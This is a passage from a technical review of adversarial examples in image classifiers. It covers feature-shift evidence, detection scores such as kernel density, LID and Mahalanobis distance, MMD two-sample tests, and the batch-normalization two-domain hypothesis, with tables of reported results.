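Accuracy therefore tracked displacement near the output rather than in the pixels. This supports premise 1 but is weaker evidence for premise 3, because a network whose logits barely move will almost always keep its prediction. The attacks also did not account for the denoisers, so 69.2% is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Adversarial and random changes of equal size

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues compared random and adversarial perturbations of the same size on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot. A network already trained on ImageNet turns each 128 × 128 color image into 4,096 features, and a separate classifier uses them to name the object. The researchers made two perturbed copies of each training image, one random and one adversarial, both at a Euclidean distance of 10 from the original. The random perturbations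 moved the features by 0.022 on average (standard deviation 0.002). The adversarial ones moved them by 2.386 (standard deviation 0.386), about 108 times as far.

Such a ratio isn't peculiar to deep networks. In a linear map from 49,152 pixel values, the worst direction can move the output up to √49,152, or about 222, times as far as a typical random direction. The result is good evidence that adversarial directions are special, but it doesn't show whether 2.386 is a large distance for natural images, because Melis and colleagues did not report the usual distance between, for example, two photographs of the same cup.

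Harmless changes to an input can also move its features, so displacement alone does not identify an adversarial input. In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) applied nine common alterations to images given to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared feature space. Noise, changes of perspective, and shifting and scaling had some of the largest effects on the image features. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these alterations are usually visible.

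### Three scores for unusual features

The feature-shift explanation holds only if displaced features land where natural features are rare. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several scores that measure this, mainly to detect attacks.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used kernel density, which estimates how crowded a region of feature space is. Up to a constant factor, the density at *x* is

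*K*(*x*) = (1/|*X*ₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*xᵢ*)‖² / σ² ),

where the sum runs over *X*ₜ, the training images of the class *t* that the network predicts for *x*. The bandwidth σ determines what counts as close. A training image with identical features adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of σ adds 0.37, and one at 3σ adds almost nothing.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 82.6% natural accuracy, the share of attacked images with a lower density than their originals ranged from 70.1% for FGSM to 98.8% for a long iterative attack. If attacks had no systematic effect on density, the share would be about 50%. But the formula uses only the predicted class. If the network labels an attacked cat "dog", a low density means that the image's features are far from those of most dogs, but they could still be close to those of other cats. When Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through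 an iterative attack, the density for the true class fell while the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step at which the prediction changed.

Two points can have the same density even though their neighbors are arranged very differently. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore measured how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance. In a space of *m* dimensions with evenly spread data, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbors by 2ᵐ, so the growth rate reveals *m*. Their estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

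LID(*x*) = −[ (1/*k*) · Σ log( *rᵢ* / *rₖ* ) ]⁻¹,

where *rᵢ* is the distance from *x* to its *i*-th nearest neighbor and the sum runs over the *k* nearest. If four neighbors lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5. A point some way outside a cluster sees most of its neighbors at similar distances, so it gets a high score.

Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the LID scores from every layer of a CIFAR-10 network and reported its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random comparison image (50% is chance). The comparison images were natural images and images with random noise. The AUC ranged from 82.4% for FGSM to 99.8% for a long iterative attack. Using kernel density instead of LID gave AUCs from 64.9% to 98.7%. LID began to separate the attacked images only in the fully connected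 layers near the end of the network, which fits the idea that the perturbation grows with depth.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

*M*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*F*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*F*(*x*) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class *c* in the training data, and Σ is the shared covariance matrix of features around their class averages. Lee and colleagues use the negative of this quantity as a confidence score. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference by the ordinary spread in its direction. A displacement of 1 adds 1 to the quantity where the standard deviation is 1, but 100 where it is 0.1. Because the formula uses the nearest class, whatever the network predicts, a large value means the features are far from every class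 average. It therefore suits the feature-shift explanation better than kernel density does. However, movement in directions that the classifier *C* ignores can also make it large.

Lee and colleagues compared detectors built on all three scores, combining kernel density with a measure of the network's uncertainty. The table gives AUCs for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, much like PGD. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation that still causes an error. Where a cell has two figures, the left one is for a detector tuned on the same attack and the right one is for a detector tuned only on FGSM.

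| Attack | Density and uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 82.3% / 16.2% | 96.3% / 95.4% | 99.6% / 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% / 76.8% | 88.5% / 71.9% | 91.6% / 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.9% / 56.3% | 82.2% / 77.5% | 95.8% / 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector did best on every attack, although it also combined scores from several layers and adjusted each image before scoring it. The detector that scored 16.2% usually ranked natural images as more suspicious than attacked ones, probably because of its uncertainty measure. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, a detector that used a similar measure and was trained on FGSM scored 2.7% on a long iterative attack, while one that used density alone scored 89.7%. A long attack can push an image so far past the decision boundary that the network becomes more certain about it than about natural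 images.

### Unusual features and the choice of attack

Later work confirmed that these scores depend on the attack. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made for a different network. It also reported limits when the attack fooled the model with more or less confidence.

Feinman and colleagues ran the same iterative attack in two ways, stopping one version as soon as the network made a mistake and continuing the other well beyond that point. Both left the CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 0.57%. The early-stopping version needed perturbations with an average Euclidean norm of 0.48, compared with 2.14 for the longer one, and it lowered the density for 76.4% of images instead of 98.8%. In Ma and colleagues' version of the experiment, the AUC of kernel density was 68.4%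 when the attack stopped early and 98.7% when it continued. The network therefore failed just as often when its features were only mildly unusual, which is evidence against a close link between unusual features and error.

Stronger attacks do not always make features more unusual, either. On handwritten digits, Feinman and colleagues found that the share of images with lower density fell slightly under a stronger attack, from 98.0% to 90.5%. Melis and colleagues gave the iCub a classifier that rejects any input too far from the training data of every class. Its accuracy rose against the weakest attacks and fell as the perturbations grew. They suggest that attacked images first enter sparsely populated regions of feature space, where the classifier can reject them, and then move in among the training images of another class, where it can't. If so, the feature-shift explanation may fit the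 iCub for small perturbations, while for larger ones the feature extractor gives one object the features of another.

Another problem is that Feinman et al. and Ma et al. used only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so they compared images the network got right with images it mostly got wrong. Natural images that a network misclassifies may also have unusual features, in which case part of the difference would come from the misclassification rather than the attack. Comparing attacked images with natural images that the network misclassifies would separate the two effects.

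### Similarity layer by layer

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, followed natural and adversarial features through every layer. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of features. Let each row of a matrix *X* hold the natural features of one image, and let the same row of *Y* hold the features of its attacked copy. After subtracting the average of each column,

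CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ ),

where each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images have the same pattern of similarities to one another before and after the attack, and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

In networks with ordinary training, the attack barely affected the early layers, which made up as much as a third of the network on two of the three datasets. Similarity then declined to near zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, similarity stayed high almost throughout and fell only in about the last ten layers. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reports the same difference for networks trained with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give related images similar features.

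This fits the feature-shift explanation, since the more robust networks also have more stable features. Yet Cianfarani and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still misclassified 55.8% of attacked test images, compared with 12.4% of natural ones. Either the drop in similarity over the last few layers accounts for the additional errors, or CKA does not detect the feature changes that cause them.

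CKA can miss some changes. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) points out that it describes a set of images, not a single image. Because CKA subtracts averages, an attack that added the same vector to the features of every image would leave it at 1, even if the vector were large enough for a discriminator to separate the two domains perfectly. If an attack instead shuffled the features at random among a large set of images, CKA would fall close to 0 even though the distribution had not changed.

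### Vision transformers and CLIP

The shift also grew with depth in a 12-layer vision transformer, a type of model that divides an image into patches and processes them together. The model carries an extra vector, the class token, from layer to layer and predicts the class from its final value. Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, compared the class tokens of 500 ImageNet images with those of their attacked copies. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, stayed high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11.

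The attack partly explains the late drop, because its goal was to make the final class token match that of a randomly chosen image (to a cosine similarity of 0.97 in later tests). The attacked token moved far from its original value, but toward the features of a natural image, so it may not look unusual.

In CLIP, researchers have studied how attacked features respond to added noise. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured the drift

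τ(*x*) = ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*T*(*x*))‖₂,

where *T* adds noise to the image or alters it in some other random way. With weak noise, adversarial images drifted slightly less than natural ones. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) had already noticed this "false stability" and offered an explanation: the attack has already moved the image along the directions to which the features are most sensitive, and random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. As Malik and colleagues increased the noise, the order reversed, and adversarial images drifted much further. They saw the reversal on eight datasets, with several kinds of noise and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the difference largely disappeared.

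Malik and colleagues conclude that attacks move features into fragile regions away from the features of natural images. Adding strong noise did bring the attacked features closer to those of natural images with the same noise, and accuracy on attacked images rose sharply. But the large distance that attacked features move under noise may mostly reflect how far the attack had moved them. If noise cancels the attack, the features return roughly to where they started, and they move just as far whether the attack had put them in an empty region or among the features of natural dog images.

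### From one input to the distribution

The average displacement does limit one kind of distribution shift. The Wasserstein distance *W* is the smallest average distance that feature vectors would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving each vector to where the attack put it is one way of doing this, so

*W*(D, D′) ≤ E‖*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)‖.

Small displacements imply that the distributions are close in this sense, but the distributions can be identical even when the displacements are large, as in the earlier swap of cats and dogs.

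The directions of the displacements are better evidence of a marginal shift than their average length. The change in the average feature vector equals the average of the individual displacement vectors. Vectors that point in unrelated directions cancel, but vectors that share a direction move the average, so there must be a marginal shift. When Malik and colleagues projected CLIP's displacement vectors onto two dimensions, the adversarial ones clustered together, far from zero. This is evidence of a marginal shift, although it doesn't show how much the natural and adversarial distributions overlap.

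A shift can be easy to detect even when each feature vector moves only a little. In the earlier example of 640 independent features that an attack raises by 0.1 each, every vector moves by about 2.5, while two natural images of the same class are typically 36 apart. The best discriminator still distinguishes natural from adversarial features correctly about 90% of the time. Researchers can see such a shift only by comparing whole samples of natural and adversarial features.

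## Statistical tests of whether the two distributions differ

A two-sample test directly addresses premise 2, that adversarial features follow a different distribution from natural ones. The researcher draws a sample from each distribution, measures how much the samples differ, and calculates how often two samples from the same distribution would differ at least that much.

### How a two-sample test works

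The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The researcher computes a statistic that grows as the samples become less alike, then finds the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, usually 5%, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

Such a test can reject when the distributions are the same, or fail to reject when they differ. The first error should happen no more than 5% of the time at that threshold. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects when the distributions differ. Power depends on the statistic, the kind and size of the difference, and the number of images. A test with low power seldom rejects even when the distributions differ, so a high p-value from it is poor evidence that they are the same.

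Researchers usually get the p-value from a permutation test. Under the null hypothesis, the labels "natural" and "adversarial" are interchangeable, so researchers pool the two samples, split the pool at random into two new groups, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as that of the original samples.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

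The most common statistic in this literature is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function *k*(*a*, *b*) that measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp( −‖*a* − *b*‖² / σ² ),

is the same one that the kernel density score used, with σ again as the bandwidth. If *x* and *x*′ are independent draws from the natural distribution, and *y* and *y*′ from the adversarial one, then

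MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the sum of the average similarities within each group, minus twice the average similarity between groups, where a kernel measures similarity. If the distributions are the same, pairs within a group are on average no more alike than pairs across groups, and the result is 0. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only when the distributions are identical. Equivalently, MMD is the largest gap between the two distributions' averages of some function *f*, where the kernel limits how complicated *f* can be. The *f* that gives the largest gap works much like a domain discriminator, with high values on one kind of input and low values on the other.

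For a small example, suppose the natural sample has feature values of 0 and 1, the adversarial sample has 3 and 4, and σ is 2. The similarity within each sample is 0.779, and the average over the four pairs across samples is 0.149. The estimate of MMD² is 0.779 + 0.779 − 2 × 0.149 = 1.26. There are six ways to split four values into a first and a second pair. The original split and the same split with the samples swapped give 1.26, and the others give −0.50 or −0.76, which is possible because an unbiased estimate can be negative. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 33%, even though the samples don't overlap. If the samples are of equal size, each must have at least four values for the p-value to be under 5%. With four values in each, there are 70 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%.

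The bandwidth σ matters just as much. The estimate is practically 0 at σ = 0.2, where each of the four values is similar only to itself, and 0.0017 at σ = 100, where all four look nearly identical.

### Early tests on raw inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied MMD to handwritten digits, Android apps described by 955 yes-or-no properties, and serum samples with five medical measurements each. They tested the inputs themselves, not a network's features. They also argued that a difference must exist, since a classifier would classify adversarial inputs correctly if those inputs followed the training distribution. This reasoning holds within each class but fails when the classes are pooled, as the earlier swap of two classes showed.

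The table gives the MMD between the training digits and several altered versions, averaged over sets of 1,000 images. The saliency-map and decision-tree attacks change a few pixels by a large amount rather than every pixel slightly.

| Change to the digits | MMD |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified test images) | 0.105 |
| Decision-tree attack, about 1 pixel | 0.100 |
| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels | 0.140 |
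| FGSM, budget 0.07 | 0.281 |
| Mirror image | 0.306 |
| Attack on a linear classifier, budget 0.25 | 0.524 |
| FGSM, budget 0.275 | 0.603 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 |
| Subsampling | 2.159 |

Blurring the digits changed the distribution more than any attack did, so a large MMD is not enough to tell that inputs were attacked. The larger FGSM budget is almost nine times the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

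Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as detected at a given sample size if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions. On the digits, detection took 10 inputs for the attack on the linear classifier, 50 for FGSM at the larger budget and 100 for the saliency-map attack. On the apps and serum samples, it took 10 to 50. The test accepted natural samples at the expected rate of about 95%. Even with 500 inputs, it did not reliably detect the decision-tree attack on the digits, which fooled the tree by changing about one pixel.

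They then repeated the test one class at a time, comparing attacked inputs with natural inputs from either the original class or the class the model wrongly predicted. Comparing with the predicted class could, in principle, distinguish the two accounts of adversarial error, because an attacked cat with the features of an ordinary dog would match natural dogs. With FGSM, 50 digits were enough to reject a match with either class. But the test used pixels, and a slightly altered 3 still looks like a 3 regardless of how the network represents it. The paper is also inconsistent about which comparison works better. Its text favors the predicted class, but its table lists equal or smaller sample sizes for the original class.

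Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that the same test usually failed to distinguish adversarial from natural images on harder data, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) recount in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*.

### Three faults and their repairs

Gao and colleagues reproduced the earlier tests' failure to detect a difference between natural and adversarial images, using six attacks on CIFAR-10. They still concluded that the two follow different distributions, and they identified three faults in the earlier tests.

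The most serious problem was the use of a Gaussian kernel on pixels. Suppose the 3,072 pixel values of an image vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The Euclidean distance between two images is then typically about 20, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a norm of at most 1.74. If the kernel's bandwidth σ matches the typical distance and the perturbation is unrelated to the difference between the images, perturbing one image lowers their similarity from 0.368 to 0.365. Most of this change cancels in the formula for MMD². Gao and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel with a deep kernel, which passes both images through a trained network and compares the outputs. Their preferred version uses the late-layer features of a classifier trained on natural images.

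The earlier tests also left the kernel's bandwidth untuned. With *n* images in each sample, the power of the test is approximately

Φ( √*n* · MMD² / *s* − *r* / (√*n* · *s*) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *r* is the rejection threshold and *s* measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. For large *n* the first term dominates, so Gao and colleagues chose the kernel's settings to maximize MMD²/*s*. They did this on one part of the data and ran the test on the rest. Tuning and testing on the same images would fit the kernel to accidental differences and make the p-values too low.

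The third fault was the assumption that adversarial images are independent of one another. An attacker might perturb the same photograph four times, or attack images that the network trained on. A sample of near-copies carries less information than its size suggests, and a permutation test that ignores this will reject too often. Gao and colleagues replaced the random splits with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by random weights

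*W*ₜ = e^(−1/*l*) · *W*ₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/*l*)) · εₜ,

where each εₜ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Neighboring weights are correlated, and a larger *l* makes the correlation last longer.

However, dependence cannot explain the 2017 failure, because dependence makes a test reject too often and the original test rejected too rarely. Gao and colleagues treat it as a separate problem of validity. The dependence in their data also seems to have been small. When they compared FGSM images with other FGSM images, the untuned Gaussian test rejected 5.2% of the time and the tuned one 7.1%, against an intended 5%. In one set of experiments they set *l* to 0.2, which gives neighboring weights a correlation of under 1%.

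The table gives their results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It lists the power of four tests against PGD and shows how much the kernel contributes.

| Kernel | 8/255 | 12/255 | 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on pixels, untuned | 2.4% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian on pixels, tuned bandwidth | 1.9% | 2.5% | 20.7% |
| Deep kernel trained on pixels | 96.7% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Deep kernel that also uses classifier features | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

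The Gaussian tests rejected the null hypothesis about as rarely as they would have on natural images, except at the largest perturbation budget, where tuning helped. Tuning alone made more of a difference on CIFAR-10. A deep kernel trained directly on pixels did almost as well as one that also used the classifier's features, so detecting the attack did not require those features. This part of the evidence is therefore more about a shift in the images than a shift in the features.

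The evidence on features comes from measuring MMD at each layer. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, Gao and colleagues found the largest discrepancy in the late layers, specifically the last convolutional block and the second-to-last layer. In another network, the three final fully connected layers showed a larger discrepancy than the six convolutional layers before them. This agrees with the finding that paired displacement grows with depth. The comparison between layers is rough because MMD depends on the bandwidth relative to the spread of features at each layer.

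### Power by attack, budget and sample size

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (June 2026) reran Gao and colleagues' test on batches of 50 attacked images. The table shows how often the test rejected the null hypothesis that the two distributions are the same, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
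|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.0% | 68.2% | 100% | 5.1% | 40.2% | 100% |
| BIM | 14.8% | 79.2% | 98.0% | 10.2% | 46.7% | 97.0% |
| PGD | 19.2% | 83.2% | 98.6% | 9.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 14.7% | 47.8% | 94.8% | 5.5% | 49.1% | 95.2% |

The test detects nearly every adversarial batch at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but at 1/255 on ImageNet its detection rate is only slightly above its 5% false-alarm rate. These figures are approximate, since in another experiment in the same paper, with the same network, budget and batch size, the test's power against PGD on CIFAR-10 was 56.2% instead of 83.2%.

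Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD mostly picks up changes in where features are centered and needs many images to pick up changes in how they spread. Their variance discrepancy measures spread alone. For a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a distribution is

*V* = 1 − E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)],

and the statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the two samples. Take the natural values 0 and 1 again, with σ at 2, so that *V* is 0.221. Adversarial values of 3 and 4 have the same spread, and the variance discrepancy is 0 despite the obvious shift. Adversarial values of −1 and 2 have the same center as the natural ones but a spread of 0.895. The variance discrepancy is then 0.45, while the estimate of MMD² is −0.26. Given enough data MMD would detect this change too, but small samples favor a statistic aimed at the right property.

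The full method, USAD, combines the previous statistic with one for local stability. To compute the second statistic, USAD adds Gaussian noise to each image many times, records how the features vary, and compares these patterns of variation between the natural and attacked samples.

The table shows the power of each test against PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, by the number of attacked images in the batch.

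| Test | 10 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on features, from Gao and colleagues | 29.2% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| Local stability | 48.6% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Variance discrepancy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test of spread needs only ten images to detect the difference, while the MMD test still misses it in one batch in six with fifty images. This matters for the feature-shift explanation because it implies that attacked features differ from natural ones in their spread as well as their average position.

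The tests lose power quickly when natural images are mixed into the batch. In batches of 50 images with 10 attacked, the variance discrepancy rejected 77.8% of the time, but USAD fell to 35.0% and the MMD test to 5.2%. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the attacked share roughly quadruples the effective sample size needed for the same power. The effective sample size is *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of reference images and *m* the number of new ones, so it cannot exceed *n*. With 100 reference images, raising *m* from 50 to 1,000 increases it only from 33 to 91. In batches of 1,000 images at a budget of 8/255, USAD detected 96.1% of batches when 10% of the images were attacked and 6.7% when 1% were.

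### Harmless shifts and raw pixels

A two-sample test checks for any difference between distributions, whatever its source. Zhou and colleagues compared a PGD attack at 4/255 with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of unmodified photographs in the same ten classes. They used batches of 50 and the usual 5% threshold.

| Statistic | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | PGD batches flagged | PGD batches flagged when the threshold flags 1% of CIFAR-10.1 |
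|---|---|---|---|
| Local stability | 7.77% | 100% | 99.57% |
| Variance discrepancy | 9.75% | 100% | 99.93% |

Both statistics were far larger for the attack than for the new photographs. This is better evidence for premise 2 than rejecting the null hypothesis alone, because it compares the adversarial shift with a natural one. But it is only one comparison, and the natural shift was mild. Fog, blur or a different camera could change the spread of features much more. Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the null hypothesis that the distributions are identical with one that allows them to differ by as much as acceptable natural shifts do.

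Tests on raw pixels still perform badly. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan et al., October 2026) reproduced an older benchmark, Failing Loudly, which measures how well statistical tests detect various changes to image collections. The paper applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the distribution of a single number in two samples, to each of the 3,072 pixel values. A correction for multiple testing lowered the significance threshold for each value from 5% to about 0.0016%. The paper also applied the KS test to 32 random combinations of pixels, and it tested MMD with a Gaussian kernel.

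With 1,000 images per sample on CIFAR-10, neither KS test detected an FGSM shift in any of 15 comparisons, five for each of three attacked shares (10%, 50% and 100% of the images). MMD detected a shift in one comparison (7%), about as many as a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce by chance. By contrast, when the benchmark both transformed images and removed some classes, all three tests detected the shift about 60% of the time. Pullu and colleagues attribute the FGSM result to perturbations that target the decision boundary but barely change the distribution of any pixel.

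This result is compatible with the success of tests on features. Features are a fixed function of pixels, so if two sets of images have different feature distributions, their pixel distributions must also differ. If a feature test detects an attack that a pixel test misses, the pixel test lacked statistical power. Fifty images can be enough to detect a difference in a late layer with a suitable statistic, while 1,000 may not be enough in pixel space with a poor statistic.

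### Size and cause

A statistically significant difference can also be very small. In the earlier example, an attack raises one feature by a tenth of its standard deviation. With 10,000 values from each distribution, a standard test for a difference in means would typically give a p-value of about one in a trillion, yet the total variation distance would be only 4%.

Power at a known sample size is more informative than a p-value, since it puts a lower limit on the shift. Let *t* be the total variation distance between natural and adversarial features. With *m* independent images, no test can reject attacked batches more often than natural ones by more than

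1 − (1 − *t*)ᵐ.

The variance discrepancy test rejected essentially every batch of ten images attacked at 4/255, against about 5% of natural batches, so the total variation distance must be at least 26%. The MMD test rejected 83.2% of attacked batches of 50, which implies a minimum distance of only 3%. Because neither test uses labels, the 26% is a lower limit on the marginal shift. This is good support for premise 2, at least for one network and one attack. But by the earlier total variation bound, marginal shift alone could explain the ordinary WideResNet's rise in error under AutoAttack only if the distance were about 95% or more. The true distance may be that large, but the tests don't establish it.

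The tests also don't show whether the shift they detect causes any errors. Like a discriminator, a test may respond to movement in directions that don't affect the classifier's output. These directions make up at least 55 of the 64 dimensions in the feature space of Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-18.

Attackers may also be able to avoid some of the shift. Zhou and colleagues designed attacks to increase the classifier's loss while keeping the test statistic small. When an attack targeted the test based on the variance discrepancy, the test's power on ten images fell from 100% to 18.6%, and it reached only 61.4% on fifty. USAD was harder to evade. Its power against an attack that targeted it was 81.8% on ten images and 100% on thirty.

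The amount of shift also does not increase with the strength of the attack. At a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM changed the spread of features by 0.140, PGD by 0.080, the Carlini-Wagner attack by 0.070 and AutoAttack by 0.046. FGSM is usually the weakest of the four and AutoAttack the strongest. If the change in spread made the classifier fail, the order should have been closer to the reverse.

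## Batch normalization and the two-domain hypothesis

Many image classifiers use batch normalization layers, which record the mean and variance of each feature during training and use those fixed values to normalize every later input. If an attack changes the features' means and variances, the stored values no longer match them. Several groups saw this mismatch as evidence for the two-domain hypothesis, the claim that natural and adversarial images come from two different distributions that a network must handle separately. Later experiments traced much of this evidence to a part of the layer other than the stored means and variances.

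### How batch normalization works

A convolutional network, the most common kind of image classifier in this literature, arranges its activations in channels. Each channel holds the responses of one learned filter at every position in the image. During training the network processes images in small groups called batches. For each channel, a batch normalization layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all images and positions in the batch, then turns each activation *z* into

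*z*′ = γ · (*z* − μ) / σ + β.

Batch normalization computes the normalization statistics μ and σ directly from the data. The network learns the affine parameters, scale γ and offset β, along with its other weights.

At test time the network may have to classify a single image, so the layer uses running averages of the training statistics instead. After each training batch it updates the stored mean by

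μ̂ ← (1 − τ) · μ̂ + τ · μ,

where τ is a small constant, and it updates the stored variance in the same way.

Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2, a stored standard deviation of 0.5, a scale of 1.5 and an offset of 0.2. An activation of 3 becomes 3.2. If an attack raises every activation in the channel by 0.5, every output rises by 1.5, because the stored mean stays at 2. If the layer took its mean from the attacked batch, the mean would be 2.5 and the outputs would be the same as before the attack.

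Mixed batches create a different problem. Suppose a channel's activations have a mean of 0 on natural images and 1 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. After normalization, but before the affine step, the natural activations average −0.45 and the adversarial ones +0.45, so neither group is centered on zero.

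### Mixed training on ImageNet

The two-domain hypothesis came out of a puzzle about adversarial training. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tested it with PGD-2000, a 2,000-step version of PGD, and each attack aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy under this attack was 20.9% after training on natural and adversarial images together, and 39.2% after training on adversarial images alone. It was surprising that including correctly labeled natural images lowered accuracy so much.

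Xie and Yuille suspected that the normalization layers caused the loss of robustness. They kept both natural and adversarial images in training but gave each kind its own batches and its own batch normalization layers, while sharing all the convolutional filters. At test time, the user has to choose which set of normalization layers to use.

| Training images | Normalization | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
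|---|---|---|
| Natural and adversarial | One shared batch normalization | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | One batch normalization | 39.2% |
| Natural and adversarial | Separate batch normalization, adversarial branch | 38.3% |
| Natural and adversarial | Group normalization | 39.0% |

With separate layers, the adversarial branch was almost as robust as a network trained only on adversarial images. The natural branch reached 79.3% on natural images, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinary network. Group normalization worked equally well. It computes its statistics within each image, so it never mixes those of natural and adversarial images.

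From these results, Xie and Yuille inferred that natural and adversarial images belong to different domains, and that a single set of statistics describes their mixture badly. As evidence, they plotted the stored means and variances of 20 randomly chosen channels. The values differed clearly between the two branches and tended to be larger in the adversarial one. They also cited earlier work in which detectors had learned to separate natural images from adversarial ones.

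Xie and Yuille noted exceptions. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a network with shared batch normalization stayed robust in their tests, and other groups had reported the same for small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggested that smaller perturbations and simpler images leave a smaller gap between the domains, making it easier for one network to handle both.

### AdvProp and gated normalization

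AdvProp, introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), uses separate batch normalization layers for natural and adversarial images to improve accuracy on natural images. During training, adversarial images pass through an auxiliary set of these layers, which is discarded afterward. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 reached 79.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 77.0% when adversarial images were added through shared layers, and 79.8% with AdvProp.

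Xie and colleagues also tried to measure the distance between the domains. They classified natural images twice with the same network, once using the main batch normalization layers and once using the auxiliary ones, and took the difference in accuracy as the mismatch. The difference was 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 points in a much larger one. They attribute the smaller difference to large networks learning more similar representations of natural and adversarial images. But the two sets of layers differ in their affine parameters as well as their statistics, and this measure doesn't separate the two effects.

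Separate layers also helped when the altered images weren't adversarial. When Xie and colleagues added another set of layers for natural images altered by rotation, shearing and similar operations, the smallest network's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, extended the hypothesis to several domains, one for natural images and one for each type of perturbation. They used three types, limited by the max norm, by the Euclidean norm, and by the sum of absolute pixel changes. Each type has its own branch in every normalization layer, and a small subnetwork called a gate estimates which branch suits the input. If *g*ₖ is the gate's confidence in branch *k*, the output is

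*z*′ = Σ *g*ₖ · BNₖ(*z*).

The gate removes the need to choose a branch by hand. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network with these layers scored 48.7% when an image counted as correct only if every attack failed on it. The best earlier method scored 37.9%, and a gated version with only two branches, natural and adversarial, scored 20.7%.

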